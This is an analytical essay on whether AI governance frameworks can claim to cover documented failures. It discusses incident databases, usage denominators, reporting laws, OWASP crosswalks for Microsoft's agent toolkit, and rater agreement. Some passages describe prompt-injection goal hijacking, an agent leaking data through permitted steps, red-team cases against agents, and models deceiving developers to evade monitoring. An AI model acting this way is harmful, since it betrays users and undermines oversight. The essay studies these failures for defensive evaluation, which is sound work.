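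News outlets differ in which AI failures they cover, and a database built on news inherits those differences. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to sort the negative effects described in the articles into the domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common overall, but Indian and Israeli outlets gave them a much smaller share of coverage than outlets in the other four countries. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use and left-leaning ones about socioeconomic and environmental harm. Risks from the way people interact with AI, such as trusting a chatbot too much, got little attention. The researchers could retrieve the full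 text of only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls, so the sample itself has gaps.

Uneven reporting can badly distort a coverage figure. Suppose a framework has good controls for vehicle crashes and none for unfair credit scoring. In one year there are 100 crashes and 1,000 unfair credit refusals, and a database records 50 of the crashes and 10 of the refusals. The framework covers 83% of the incidents in the database but only 9% of those that happened.

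### Four difficulties for editors

After an event reaches the AIID, editors must decide what its entry should contain. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) describe four recurring difficulties in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*.

Some incidents have no clear start or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm entered the process. The end is also unclear, because the accusations left families in severe financial trouble and many children went into foster care. The Dutch government resigned over the affair. The AIID lists the scandal as a single entry, Incident 101, although each family's case could reasonably be a separate incident. A company checking its framework against the database would count the scandal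 once, the same as the dispute over Moffatt's airfare.

Disinformation campaigns pose a similar problem because they can run for years and change over time. Atherton and McGregor now let editors create one record for a campaign and another for a single episode within it, such as a widely reported deepfake. This makes both easier to find, but anyone who adds up the entries counts the episode twice.

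Some recorded incidents are nearly identical. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has many entries for crashes that involve the same car models and driving software. The causes sometimes differ. One Tesla reportedly braked without warning in a tunnel, while another mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. But the reports often lack the technical detail needed to tell one crash from another. Chatbots can produce even more repeats, because a small error rate among millions of users can affect thousands of people in the same way. The AIID classes a separate event as a "variant" of a known incident if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. This saves the editors from writing a full record for each one, but the number of incidents then no longer reflects the number of events. A framework that does nothing about a very common mistake might therefore miss only one entry in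 the database.

Some harms fall on society more than on any one person. Incident 348 concerns YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which reportedly showed more election-fraud content to users who already doubted the election's legitimacy. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, though polarised politics may harm everyone. The AIID included the case, but Paeth and colleagues say such incidents are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. The 2026 guide tells editors to treat a study of a general pattern as an issue rather than an incident if it identifies no specific events, so a similar finding might not be recorded as an incident today.

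Finally, some facts about an incident are unavailable. Outsiders rarely know which version of a model was running or how many people it affected. The company may not know either, if its logs recorded too little or somebody destroyed them. Causation is also uncertain, because it depends on what would have happened without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps. These gaps weaken a coverage claim most where it links a control to its effect.

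### A record that keeps changing

The published count of AIID incidents for 2025 rose from 346 in January 2026 to 362 in April 2026, most likely because of how the editors date entries. Atherton and McGregor tell them to use the date of the harmful event, and to use the date of a lawsuit or news report only if they cannot establish when the event happened. If a court case in February 2026 reveals a failure from March 2025, the total for 2025 goes up by one. The Air Canada case raised the total for 2022 in the same way more than a year after the event.

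Totals can also fall, because editors may remove an incident if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, and they merge records that describe the same event. The OECD began using language models to select incidents in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries by the new method, so its count for an earlier year can change without any new information about that year. The AIID publishes dated snapshots, so an author can easily state which one a coverage claim refers to.

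Combining the collections does not establish the total number of incidents either. A 2026 register combines 25,824 records from seven collections, with a warning that some are duplicates. The collections also borrow from one another. By May 2024, 25 of the AIID's incidents had come from AIAAIC. This borrowing matters when researchers use the overlap between databases to estimate how many incidents none of them recorded, because the usual method assumes that the databases find incidents independently.

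### Counting harm without counting use

Even a clean record with no duplicates would not show whether AI systems were becoming safer. The number of recorded incidents is roughly the product of three quantities:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{uses} \times \text{harms per use} \times \text{share of harms recorded}$$

Suppose people use a system 10 million times in a year, one use in 100,000 causes harm, and a database records a tenth of those harms. The database will record 10 incidents. If it records 20 the next year, use may have doubled, the system may have become twice as dangerous, or journalists may have reported twice as large a share of the harms. Use may also have quadrupled while the system became twice as safe.

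*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls the lack of data on how much AI systems are used the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Self-driving cars are the exception, because regulators know how many miles the cars have driven and can calculate crashes per million miles. For deepfakes, nobody has agreed whether to count the files people generate, the people who see them, or the situations in which one could do damage. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but no regulator knows how many hiring decisions the software influences.

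Hospitals have better records, but their rate of adverse events depends on the denominator they choose. A hospital could divide the number of adverse events by the number of outputs its AI systems produce, the number of clinical decisions in which a doctor responds to an output, or the number of patient encounters in which a system is running. A single stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so dividing by outputs would make the same harms look much rarer than dividing by encounters.

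Mengesha and colleagues try to separate the three quantities. The analyst first writes a question with four parts, called SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event, and the timeframe. The question takes the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, then a combination of partial sources, then expert judgement. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

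The problem falls into one of four groups, based on a comparison of the two periods. It is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling. It is "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but harm per exposure is rising, and "receding" if neither is getting worse. If the evidence is too weak to tell, the problem is unclassifiable.

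Their main example covers US users' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The risk event is a reply that encourages the user or fails to discourage them. The researchers took OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, and applied it to all chatbots. They also used OpenAI's data on how often its models responded badly.

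| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% | Nearly halved |

The problem appears to have grown sixfold by raw count, but estimated total harm grew much less and estimated harm per conversation fell, which puts the problem in the "mitigating" group. The paper's simulation gives that classification only a 59% chance of being right, with a 32% chance that the evidence supports no classification and a 10% chance that the problem is escalating. Even 59% may be too high, because the improvement rests on one company's measurements of its own product. The 0.15% figure also stays fixed across both years, so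 the tripling of exposure reflects only the growth in users.

The method works less well when people cause harm on purpose, because attackers do not disclose their attacks and their failed attempts usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

Their approach separates use from danger, which regulators need to set priorities. It does not help find failures outside the known classes, because analysts have to name a risk event before looking for it. They acknowledge that it will not identify new ways for AI to cause harm.

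### What the law requires companies to report

Legal duties to report incidents could fill some of the gaps, because they apply to failures that no journalist has heard about, but the main ones so far are narrow.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | In application since August 2025 |
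| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Originally due in August 2026, but tied to a disputed timetable |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
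| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, as California defines them | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

In April 2026, Santoro expected the incident reporting rules in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act to take effect that August, as the Act originally provided. But in November 2025 the European Commission had proposed postponing the rules for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, to December 2027 at the latest for some and August 2028 for others. Article 73 applies only to these systems, so the date when companies must start reporting depends on the amended timetable, and the original August date is unreliable.

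The EU and the American states also require reports of different events. Under the EU Act, a serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not count. California lists four kinds of event. Three involve actual harm: harm from a catastrophic risk, tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers must report this even if nobody is hurt. An earlier version of New York's law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a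 billion dollars in damage, before the state adopted California's definition.

None of these laws would have helped Jake Moffatt much. California's and New York's laws cover only frontier developers and extreme events, and his loss of about $650 would be hard to describe as serious harm to property under the EU's law.

Most of what companies do report will also stay out of public view. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the two EU articles go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and that neither American law requires public disclosure. A regulator could therefore hold a report of a failure that refutes a published coverage claim without the public knowing.

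According to Sidhu and colleagues, some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss, whatever its severity, but this would give the authorities many more reports to read. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats mandatory thresholds, voluntary channels and near-miss reporting as separate design choices that suit different circumstances. Other high-risk industries maintain systems for reporting near misses, but AI has no widely used equivalent.

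### What an incomplete record is good for

The people who run the databases know about these gaps but defend the work. Atherton and McGregor describe the AIID as a curated archive that works best as a map of documented events and institutional responses, and is weakest when researchers treat it as a complete census. Paeth and colleagues add that aviation and cybersecurity have learned from incidents despite missing facts, and that the AI field should too.

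Advocates of AI incident reporting often cite aviation as an example. According to the AI Incident Database, air deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970 because of decades of improvements to safety systems and training, driven partly by the industry's study of its own failures. Most uses of AI lack a measure comparable to passenger miles from which to calculate such a rate. Still, engineers can learn from a single crash without knowing the rate, just as an airline can read about the Air Canada case and check its own chatbot.

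Mengesha and colleagues, who include McGregor, argue that so much harm goes unreported that even an incident database with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm. This works best for discrete events such as deaths and crashes. Their chatbot study estimated a minimum of between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations in 2025, nearly all from two AIID entries. One reported OpenAI's own statistic about users who show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other assessed chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. That minimum therefore depends on how a program reads two summaries. The AIID also records allegations without judging whether they are true, so some of the incidents it counts may not have happened as described.

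Gaps in incident records hardly matter for finding a counterexample to a coverage claim, but they make the claim much harder to support. The incidents most likely to be missing are slow, widely spread and outside the reach of the English-language press. These are also the incidents that a list of failure classes drawn from news reports is least likely to cover.

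## Matching a framework's rules to a published list of risks

Authors most often support a coverage claim with a crosswalk, a table that matches each risk on a published list to the control meant to address it. If every risk has a control, they report full coverage. A crosswalk does not rely on incident records, so gaps in those records do not affect it. But it shows only that each listed risk has been matched to a control. The list may be incomplete, and the controls may not work.

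### Ten risks, ten ticks

In April 2026 Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, free software that checks each action an AI agent tries to take with its tools against a company's rules before allowing it. Microsoft's announcement, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, calls it the "first toolkit to address all 10 OWASP agentic AI risks" with fast, rule-based enforcement. The ten risks come from OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, which is separate from its list for language-model applications. The agentic list includes memory poisoning, which OWASP held back from the other list, so whether a framework's rules must be matched to that risk depends on which list is used.

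Microsoft's own team made the mapping. The announcement names at least one component for each risk, and a longer version in the project's documentation, Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Top 10*, marks all ten risks as "Covered".

The tick in the first row is for goal hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent starts to pursue the attacker's aims. Microsoft pairs this risk with the engine that enforces the rules. In its example, an agent with read-only permission tries to delete a production database and the engine refuses. This limits what a hijacked agent can do but does not stop the hijacking. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit does not detect planted instructions that corrupt an agent's reasoning. The toolkit also does not detect a harmful sequence of steps if the rules permit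 each one. For example, an agent that may both read a database and send Slack messages could post the customer list to a public channel. The tick is therefore accurate only when the rules forbid what the hijacker wants the agent to do.

### Two mappings of the same toolkit

The project has also published a graded mapping, Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)*, which carries a notice that it is an internal self-assessment and not a third-party audit. It rates coverage as full for eight risks and partial for three. One of the eight, agent untraceability, is not on OWASP's list, so the mapping rates coverage as full for seven of OWASP's ten risks.

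| Risk | Why the first mapping marks it "Covered" | Why the graded mapping marks it "Partial" |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | A bill of materials tracks where models, data and software came from | The toolkit does not generate a software bill of materials or scan dependencies for vulnerabilities |
| Memory and context poisoning | Access rules protect the agent's memory, and several models cross-check claims | The toolkit does not isolate memory or check its integrity |
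| Human-agent trust exploitation | People must approve high-risk actions | The toolkit has no built-in approval workflow |

The two mappings directly contradict each other in the last row, since the first gives the location of the code for the approval workflow. The two documents may describe different versions or different parts of the toolkit. In the supply chain row, the component that the first mapping cites is a specification document.

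The mappings also differ where both claim full coverage. For identity and privilege abuse, the first mapping relies on cryptographic identities that limit what each agent may do. The graded mapping relies on role-based permissions and on removing personal data from messages. Removing the data protects it but does little to stop an agent from using permissions it should not have. A reader who saw only the two ticks would assume that they referred to the same control.

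### What the toolkit's own checks test

The toolkit includes a command that grades an installation. In the example in Microsoft's *Tutorial 18 — Compliance Verification & Attestation*, it returns grade A, 100% coverage and "10/10 controls present", along with a signed record for auditors and a badge that developers can display on the project's page. In basic mode, the command tests whether each control is installed by loading its software module and looking for a named component inside it.

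An installed control may do nothing. Microsoft warns that the toolkit allows every action if nobody has loaded any rules, so an installation with no rules could get grade A. In its graded mapping, Microsoft also reports two incidents that it traced to placeholder functions, which were supposed to verify trust but approved everything. A check that only confirms that the function exists would pass the placeholder.

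The ten risks in this check also differ from OWASP's ten. OWASP's sixth risk is memory and context poisoning, but the check's sixth is insufficient logging, and the check's list omits both memory poisoning and cascading failures. "10 of 10" in the announcement and "10/10" on the screen therefore refer to different sets of risks. The tutorial's sample record is dated July 2025, five months before OWASP published its list, so the check's names may come from an earlier draft.

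The tutorial then maps the same ten controls to five legal and auditing frameworks. For the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, it lists three: protection against prompt injection, logging and agent identity. A sample script reports a GDPR gap only if one of the three is missing. A developer could thus go from seeing that a module loads to concluding that the company has no GDPR gap, without anyone having checked how it handles personal data.

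A second mode reads a record from the running system that lists the loaded rules, whether they deny anything, the registered tools and the destination of the logs. Its strict setting fails the installation if this evidence is weak or absent, which should catch the case with no rules. Even this mode checks only how the controls are set up, so it doesn't show what they have stopped.

The announcement also cites more than 9,500 software tests. Tests like these can show that the engine blocks actions the rules forbid, but not that a company's rules forbid the right actions. Microsoft lists the tests among its open-source engineering practices and does not present them as tests against recorded failures.

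So "10 of 10" means that Microsoft's engineers named something for each entry on OWASP's list, which anyone can look up. It doesn't measure how many attacks the toolkit would stop. It is also a weak reason to choose one product over another, because Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* offers mitigations for the same list using a different set of the company's products. People who repeat the claim tend to leave out its qualifications. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* repeated the ten-risk mapping and the test count but not the limitations.

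The Air Canada case has no obvious place among the ten risks. The nearest is human-agent trust exploitation. The first mapping defines this as attackers taking advantage of misplaced trust, which doesn't fit because nobody attacked Jake Moffatt. The graded mapping defines it as people trusting an agent's output too much and skipping validation, which does fit. But neither mapping's control would have helped, because the toolkit governs agents' actions, not what they say, and the chatbot only answered a question.

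### Grades instead of ticks

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, make a claim very close to the one at issue here. They describe three properties of a governance system (continuous monitoring, anticipation, and restrictions that the system can tighten but never loosen by itself) as "collectively sufficient for documented failure modes". Their software, RiskGate, tracks an agent's behaviour over time and allows an action $x$ only if

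$$S(x) \ge U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $S$ is the evidence that the agent can act correctly, and $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin. The other three terms estimate risks that a check on a single action would miss: $U$ is drift in the agent's behaviour, $SB$ is unequal treatment of different groups, and $RG$ is the gap between how an action looks alone and what it means as part of a sequence. For example, if a second person has to approve anything over $5,000, five transfers of $4,800 to the same account would show this last kind of risk.

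Marín and Chaudhary take their list of failures from *Agents of Chaos*, in which Shapira and colleagues reported eleven case studies from two weeks of deliberate attacks on agents in a live laboratory. One set of agents got stuck in a loop for nine days, and another disclosed 124 email records to someone with no right to them. Marín and Chaudhary grade how well RiskGate's design deals with each case.

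| Grade | Cases |
|---|---|
| High (2) | Resource exhaustion; denial of service |
| Partial (8) | Disproportionate response; obeying people other than the owner; disclosure of sensitive information; influence of the provider's values; harm to an agent through gaslighting; identity spoofing; corruption of an agent; libellous broadcast |
| Low (1) | Collaboration between agents |

The collaboration case gets the low grade because RiskGate monitors each agent separately. The "partial" grade covers a wide range. For identity spoofing, it means RiskGate might detect the agent behaving differently after an impostor has already taken it over. For the libellous broadcast, coverage depends on whether the company has put the relevant tools under RiskGate's control.

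All eleven cases have a matching term in the formula, so a yes/no crosswalk would score 11 of 11 and hide these differences. Counting only the high grades would give 2 of 11. The totals in Microsoft's mappings also depend on whether partial matches count. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* compares the toolkit with a third OWASP list, on risks in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, and reports seven risks fully covered and three partially.

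| Mapping | Rows | Ticks in a yes/no table | Rows with the top grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, agentic risks, first mapping | 10 | 10 | No grades given |
| Microsoft, agentic risks, graded mapping | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Microsoft, Model Context Protocol risks | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Marín and Chaudhary, *Agents of Chaos* cases | 11 | 11 | 2 |

Grading is more honest than ticking, but the grades are still Marín and Chaudhary's judgements about their own design. They say that they measured no detection rates or false alarms, and that the next step is to replay the eleven cases as attacks. In their worked example, they trace the five transfers through their equations, and RiskGate blocks the fifth, apparently after four transfers worth $19,200 have gone through. Yet the rule as defined needs only three transfers, so it should have fired earlier. A test on running software would show whether the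 trace or the definition is right.

Marín and Chaudhary also use "sufficient" in a weaker sense in the body of the paper than a reader of the abstract would expect. They conjecture that any failure a fixed rule would miss raises at least one of the three risk terms. This is a claim about classifying failures, and the software may still not stop a failure that raises a term in time. They call formal completeness an open question and would add a fourth term if a new kind of failure needed one. A new failure could therefore refute the present three-term version but not the general principle.

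### Risks and measures in company documents

An outsider making a crosswalk for a company's AI governance needs to know which risks the company recognises and what it does about each. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, looked for both in the public documents of 200 companies: the 100 largest in the world by market value in December 2025, and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and extracted the passages that mentioned AI or its risks. A language model compared these passages with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, and a human reviewer then decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk. A company could count as acknowledging a risk without describing a response to it.

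| Share of the 100 largest companies | Risks acknowledged |
|---|---|
| 25–41% | Discrimination (41%), weapons and cyberattacks (35%), fraud and scams (29%), loss of privacy (26%), devaluation of human creativity (25%) |
| 12–19% | Transparency (19%), capability and robustness (18%), false information (16%), environmental harm (16%), AI security vulnerabilities (15%), disinformation (12%) |
| 1–9% | Toxic content (9%), governance failure (7%), overreliance (6%), unequal performance (4%), loss of human agency (4%), dangerous capabilities (4%), inequality and unemployment (3%), misalignment (2%), multi-agent risks (1%) |
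| 0% | Competitive dynamics, loss of consensus reality, power centralisation, AI welfare |

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. None of the 100 acknowledged power centralisation or competitive dynamics, and only four acknowledged dangerous capabilities, although 272 experts in a companion survey put all three among the five risks likely to do the most severe harm by 2030.

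The researchers had meant to record which measures addressed which risks, but companies seldom gave enough detail to connect the two. They could therefore report only that 71 of the 100 largest companies described some mitigation, not what share mitigated each risk. Only 68 acknowledged any risk, so at least three described measures against AI risks without acknowledging any.

The study shows that an outsider usually cannot check a large company's coverage, even on paper. Despite its title, it does not show that companies leave these risks unmitigated. A company may manage a risk without publishing anything about it, and only 16 of the 173 companies that received an email inviting corrections replied. The sample also leaves out leading developers that were not publicly listed, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Saeri and colleagues recommend that reporting rules require companies to name their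 risks and link each measure to the risks it addresses, which amounts to a compulsory crosswalk. The Hiroshima AI Process framework, a voluntary international reporting scheme for AI developers and deployers, does not call for that link, even in the version released in May 2026.

### What strict traceability gives

Aviation has required such links for decades. DO-178C, published in 2011, is the standard for certifying the software on aircraft. Its central requirement is traceability, which *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) proposes to adapt for AI governance. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, engineers must link four levels: system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements, and source code. Every requirement must lead to code and to a test, and every piece of code must trace back to a requirement. Code with no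 requirement behind it is a certification finding, even if it works correctly.

Crosswalks usually map risks to controls, but not controls back to risks. A check in the reverse direction on Microsoft's toolkit would identify which risk each of its seven packages addresses. The announcement does not list Agent Lightning, the package that governs how agents learn through trial and error, next to any of the ten risks. The package may well be useful, but aviation's rules would require someone to document its purpose. The same check would flag the companies that reported mitigations without naming a risk.

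A set of requirements is complete under DO-178C when every requirement has evidence and every piece of software has a reason to exist. Engineers can verify this because the set is fixed, but the check covers only the requirements somebody wrote down. If nobody thought to require that an aircraft handle a certain situation, the requirements, code and tests can all match while the aircraft still handles it badly.

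Zietsman's example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers can specify the right manoeuvres in a large look-up table and then prove mathematically that a neural network gives the same answers as the table for every possible input. But the table assumes perfect sensors and a cooperative other aircraft. If the other aircraft does not cooperate, the proof still holds but no longer assures that the system will avoid a collision. Likewise, having a control for every row of OWASP's list does not ensure that an AI framework covers a failure missing from the list.

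DO-178C also distinguishes having evidence from having adequate evidence. Evidence must demonstrate the property it is cited for, and someone other than the person who produced it must be able to review it. By that standard, a check that a module loads is evidence only that the module is installed.

### Can governance documents meet the same standard?

Traceability breaks down for AI systems themselves. A neural network's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can trace a particular output to a line in a requirements document. Zietsman accepts this but argues that the documents that govern an AI system are different. A company policy, or the written instructions given to an agent, is a fixed text that an assessor can examine before anyone deploys the system. Zietsman would require three things of it:

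1. Each claim names the check that would verify it, and each check leads back to a claim.
2. The document states when it stops being valid, for example after a change in the data that the system uses.
3. The document specifies in advance what evidence would count as sufficient.

An expiry condition would be an easy improvement to any crosswalk. A line such as "recheck when OWASP publishes a new edition" would tell readers when to stop relying on it. Zietsman scored 34 governance files written for AI systems and found that none included one.

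The rest of the evidence is thinner. Zietsman both designed and applied the seven-point scoring tool, and acknowledges the circularity. On an earlier five-point version, 37% of files fell below the threshold. Adding two criteria raised that to 94%, largely because every file scores zero on one of them. The sample is small, and no data link low scores to actual failures, so a document that scores seven might govern its system no better than one that scores three. Zietsman proposes a minimum score of six for high-risk systems. Every file in the sample would fall short of it, and Zietsman concedes that only outcome data could show whether the files or the threshold are at fault.

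Matching also faces two difficulties in principle. First, code can be tested against formal requirements, but sentences in a policy have no such formal connection to the checks they mention, and two careful readers may disagree about whether a sentence matches a check. Second, no author can specify a failure that nobody has foreseen. Zietsman proposes that the document state when people must review it, so that they can add new failures as they come to light. That makes a framework easier to correct, but it does not support a claim that the framework already covers every documented failure, since the author might have missed some.

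### The case for crosswalks

The main advantage of a crosswalk is that it can expose gaps. When the people who made the table want the framework to look good, an empty cell is close to proof that the framework has nothing for that risk, while a filled cell shows only that somebody named a control. The graded mapping of Microsoft's toolkit has no completely empty cells, but for each of its three partial rows it lists a specific gap and a suggested fix that developers can act on right away, such as having a person approve high-risk actions.

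Matching rules to a published list also takes few resources. A small company with no incident data and no means of staging attacks can still go through a list of ten risks and find one it has never thought about. The alternatives need records or experiments that may not exist for years, and a company that deploys agents this month has to decide without them.

Outsiders can audit published mappings. Without running Microsoft's software, a reader can see that one mapping includes an approval workflow and the other lists it as absent. Outside groups identified three of the gaps that Microsoft now lists among the toolkit's limitations, including the risk that it runs with no rules loaded. Critics have much less to check when a company publishes no mapping, as the 200 companies in the study by Saeri and colleagues show.

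These advantages depend on authors being willing to leave a cell empty or mark it partial, but authors who want to claim complete coverage have a reason to fill it. A useful crosswalk would therefore give each row a grade with a reason, the location of the control, and the name of someone outside the project who checked it. It would also include the backward check, so readers could see which controls have no risk attached.

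## Whether people and models sort the same incident the same way

To calculate empirical coverage from a crosswalk, someone must judge each incident report against it. Two careful readers can judge the same report differently, so the result depends partly on who read the reports. Researchers estimate this effect by having several people label the same cases separately and measuring inter-rater agreement, or how often their labels match.

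### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement, the share of cases that two raters label alike, can be high for an uninteresting reason. If both raters call nearly every incident "covered", they will agree most of the time even if neither reads the reports. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

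Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance.

Suppose two raters judge whether a framework covers each of 100 incidents.

| | Rater B: covered | Rater B: not covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: covered | 85 | 6 | 91 |
| Rater A: not covered | 6 | 3 | 9 |
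| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

They agree on 88 incidents, so observed agreement is 88%. Each rater says "covered" 91% of the time, so by chance both would say it for 0.91 × 0.91, or 82.8%, of incidents. Both would say "not covered" for 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.8%. Chance agreement is therefore 83.6%, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.88 - 0.836}{1 - 0.836} \approx 0.27$$

On a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which researchers still use widely, 0.27 is only "fair" agreement. Agreement is substantial above 0.6 and almost perfect above 0.8.

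Each rater would report 91% coverage, and a reader might take the second report as confirmation of the first. But the raters agree on only 3 of the 15 incidents that either of them called uncovered, and those 15 are the ones the framework's developers most need to study. Coverage is 85% if both raters must call an incident covered, and 97% if only one must.

Some critics think kappa is too harsh when one label dominates, because it is lower even if the raters disagree no more often. If the raters had both said "covered" for 44 incidents, both said "not covered" for 44 and split on the same 12, raw agreement would still be 88%, but kappa would be 0.76. For a coverage claim, though, kappa is more useful than raw agreement because the rare label is the one in dispute. Readers can calculate both figures if the author publishes the whole two-by-two table.

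### What agreement studies have found

Mengesha and colleagues tested the program that picks matching incidents out of the AI Incident Database for their trend estimates. The program and human raters each labelled incidents on whether the subject matched the question (a self-driving car, say) and whether the risk event matched (an injury). Three people labelled incidents for a question about self-driving cars and four for a question about chatbots, all without seeing the program's answers.

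Saeri and colleagues had people label 500 passages from company documents to check the model that did the first round of sorting in their study of 200 companies. The raters decided whether each passage acknowledged any AI risk and, if so, which of 24 risks it mentioned. Because a passage can mention several, the researchers measured agreement on the specific risks with Jaccard similarity, the number of labels two raters share divided by the number that either of them used. If one rater marks discrimination and privacy and the other marks discrimination and fraud, they share one label out of three, for a similarity of 0.33. Unlike kappa, this measure does not correct for agreement by chance.

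Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) use the same measure in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, which presents their scheme for describing AI security incidents. Two of them first coded 16 incidents and reworded the questions that gave them trouble. Three then coded five more using the revised questions.

Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious outages between April and June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs language models for customers. They classified the root cause of each outage as infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, or operations. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, built a far broader dataset of AI incidents from news in several languages and had two experts label 2,285 of them by cause, domain and risk level.

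| Study | What the raters decided | Agreement between people | Agreement between a model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues | Whether an incident matches a question about self-driving cars | κ = 0.56 | κ = 0.69 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Whether an incident matches a question about chatbots | κ = 0.68 | κ = 0.81 |
| Saeri and colleagues | Whether a passage acknowledges any AI risk | κ = 0.43–0.72 | κ = 0.64–0.88 |
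| Saeri and colleagues | Which of 24 risks it acknowledges | Jaccard 0.48–0.64 | Jaccard 0.51–0.76 |
| Bieringer and colleagues | How to describe a security incident | Jaccard 0.65–0.78 | Jaccard about 0.55 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Cause, domain and risk level | κ = 0.74 | Not reported as kappa |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Which of four causes led to an outage | κ = 0.89 | Not tested |

The self-driving question shows how disagreements build up. People agreed fairly well on the subject (kappa 0.67) and better on the risk event (0.80), but an incident counts only if both match, and kappa for that combined decision fell to 0.56. Measuring empirical coverage also requires at least two judgements per incident, one about the class and one about the control, and the second is harder than anything these raters decided.

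The coders in the security study disagreed most about the harm fields. Bieringer and colleagues attribute this to two of the three coders having much less background in the subject than the third, and conclude that coders need written guidelines. CSET's harm taxonomy had such guidelines, and its developers repeatedly revised the definitions, examples and procedure. According to Paeth and colleagues, this reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal backgrounds. Intangible harms are the hardest to classify, since it can be impossible to tell whether one occurred or merely could have.

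### Why the outage study scored so high

The engineers in the outage study had several advantages. They chose from only four classes, and a rulebook listed typical scenarios for each, such as memory leaks or misconfigured alerts. Before the main round, two raters tested a draft of the rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents and resolved their disagreements. The raters also had evidence that outsiders lack, including runtime logs and the reports that engineers write after an outage. Pittaras and McGregor, working from news stories, could mark only about half of their labels as known.

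The rulebook also had a rule for outages with several causes, which most taxonomies lack. Raters chose the cause that came first in the incident summary. This should make agreement much easier, but the first cause listed may not be the one that mattered most.

The kappa of 0.89 is uncertain because it comes from relabelling only 31 incidents, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 1.00. Ranganathan and colleagues also report raw agreement of about 90%. Both figures indicate high agreement, but they don't quite fit together. About 60% of the outages had one cause and 20% another, so chance agreement would be a little over 40%, and raw agreement of 90% would give a kappa of about 0.83. A kappa of 0.89 needs raw agreement of about 94%, or two disagreements in 31, so the 90% may be a loose rounding.

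These conditions are hard to reproduce for a claim about all documented AI failures, which include discrimination, fraud, crashes and bad advice, mostly without internal logs. A framework's author could get a high kappa by narrowing the claim to one company's outages, but that result would not show how consistently other failures can be sorted.

### One false tip, several labels

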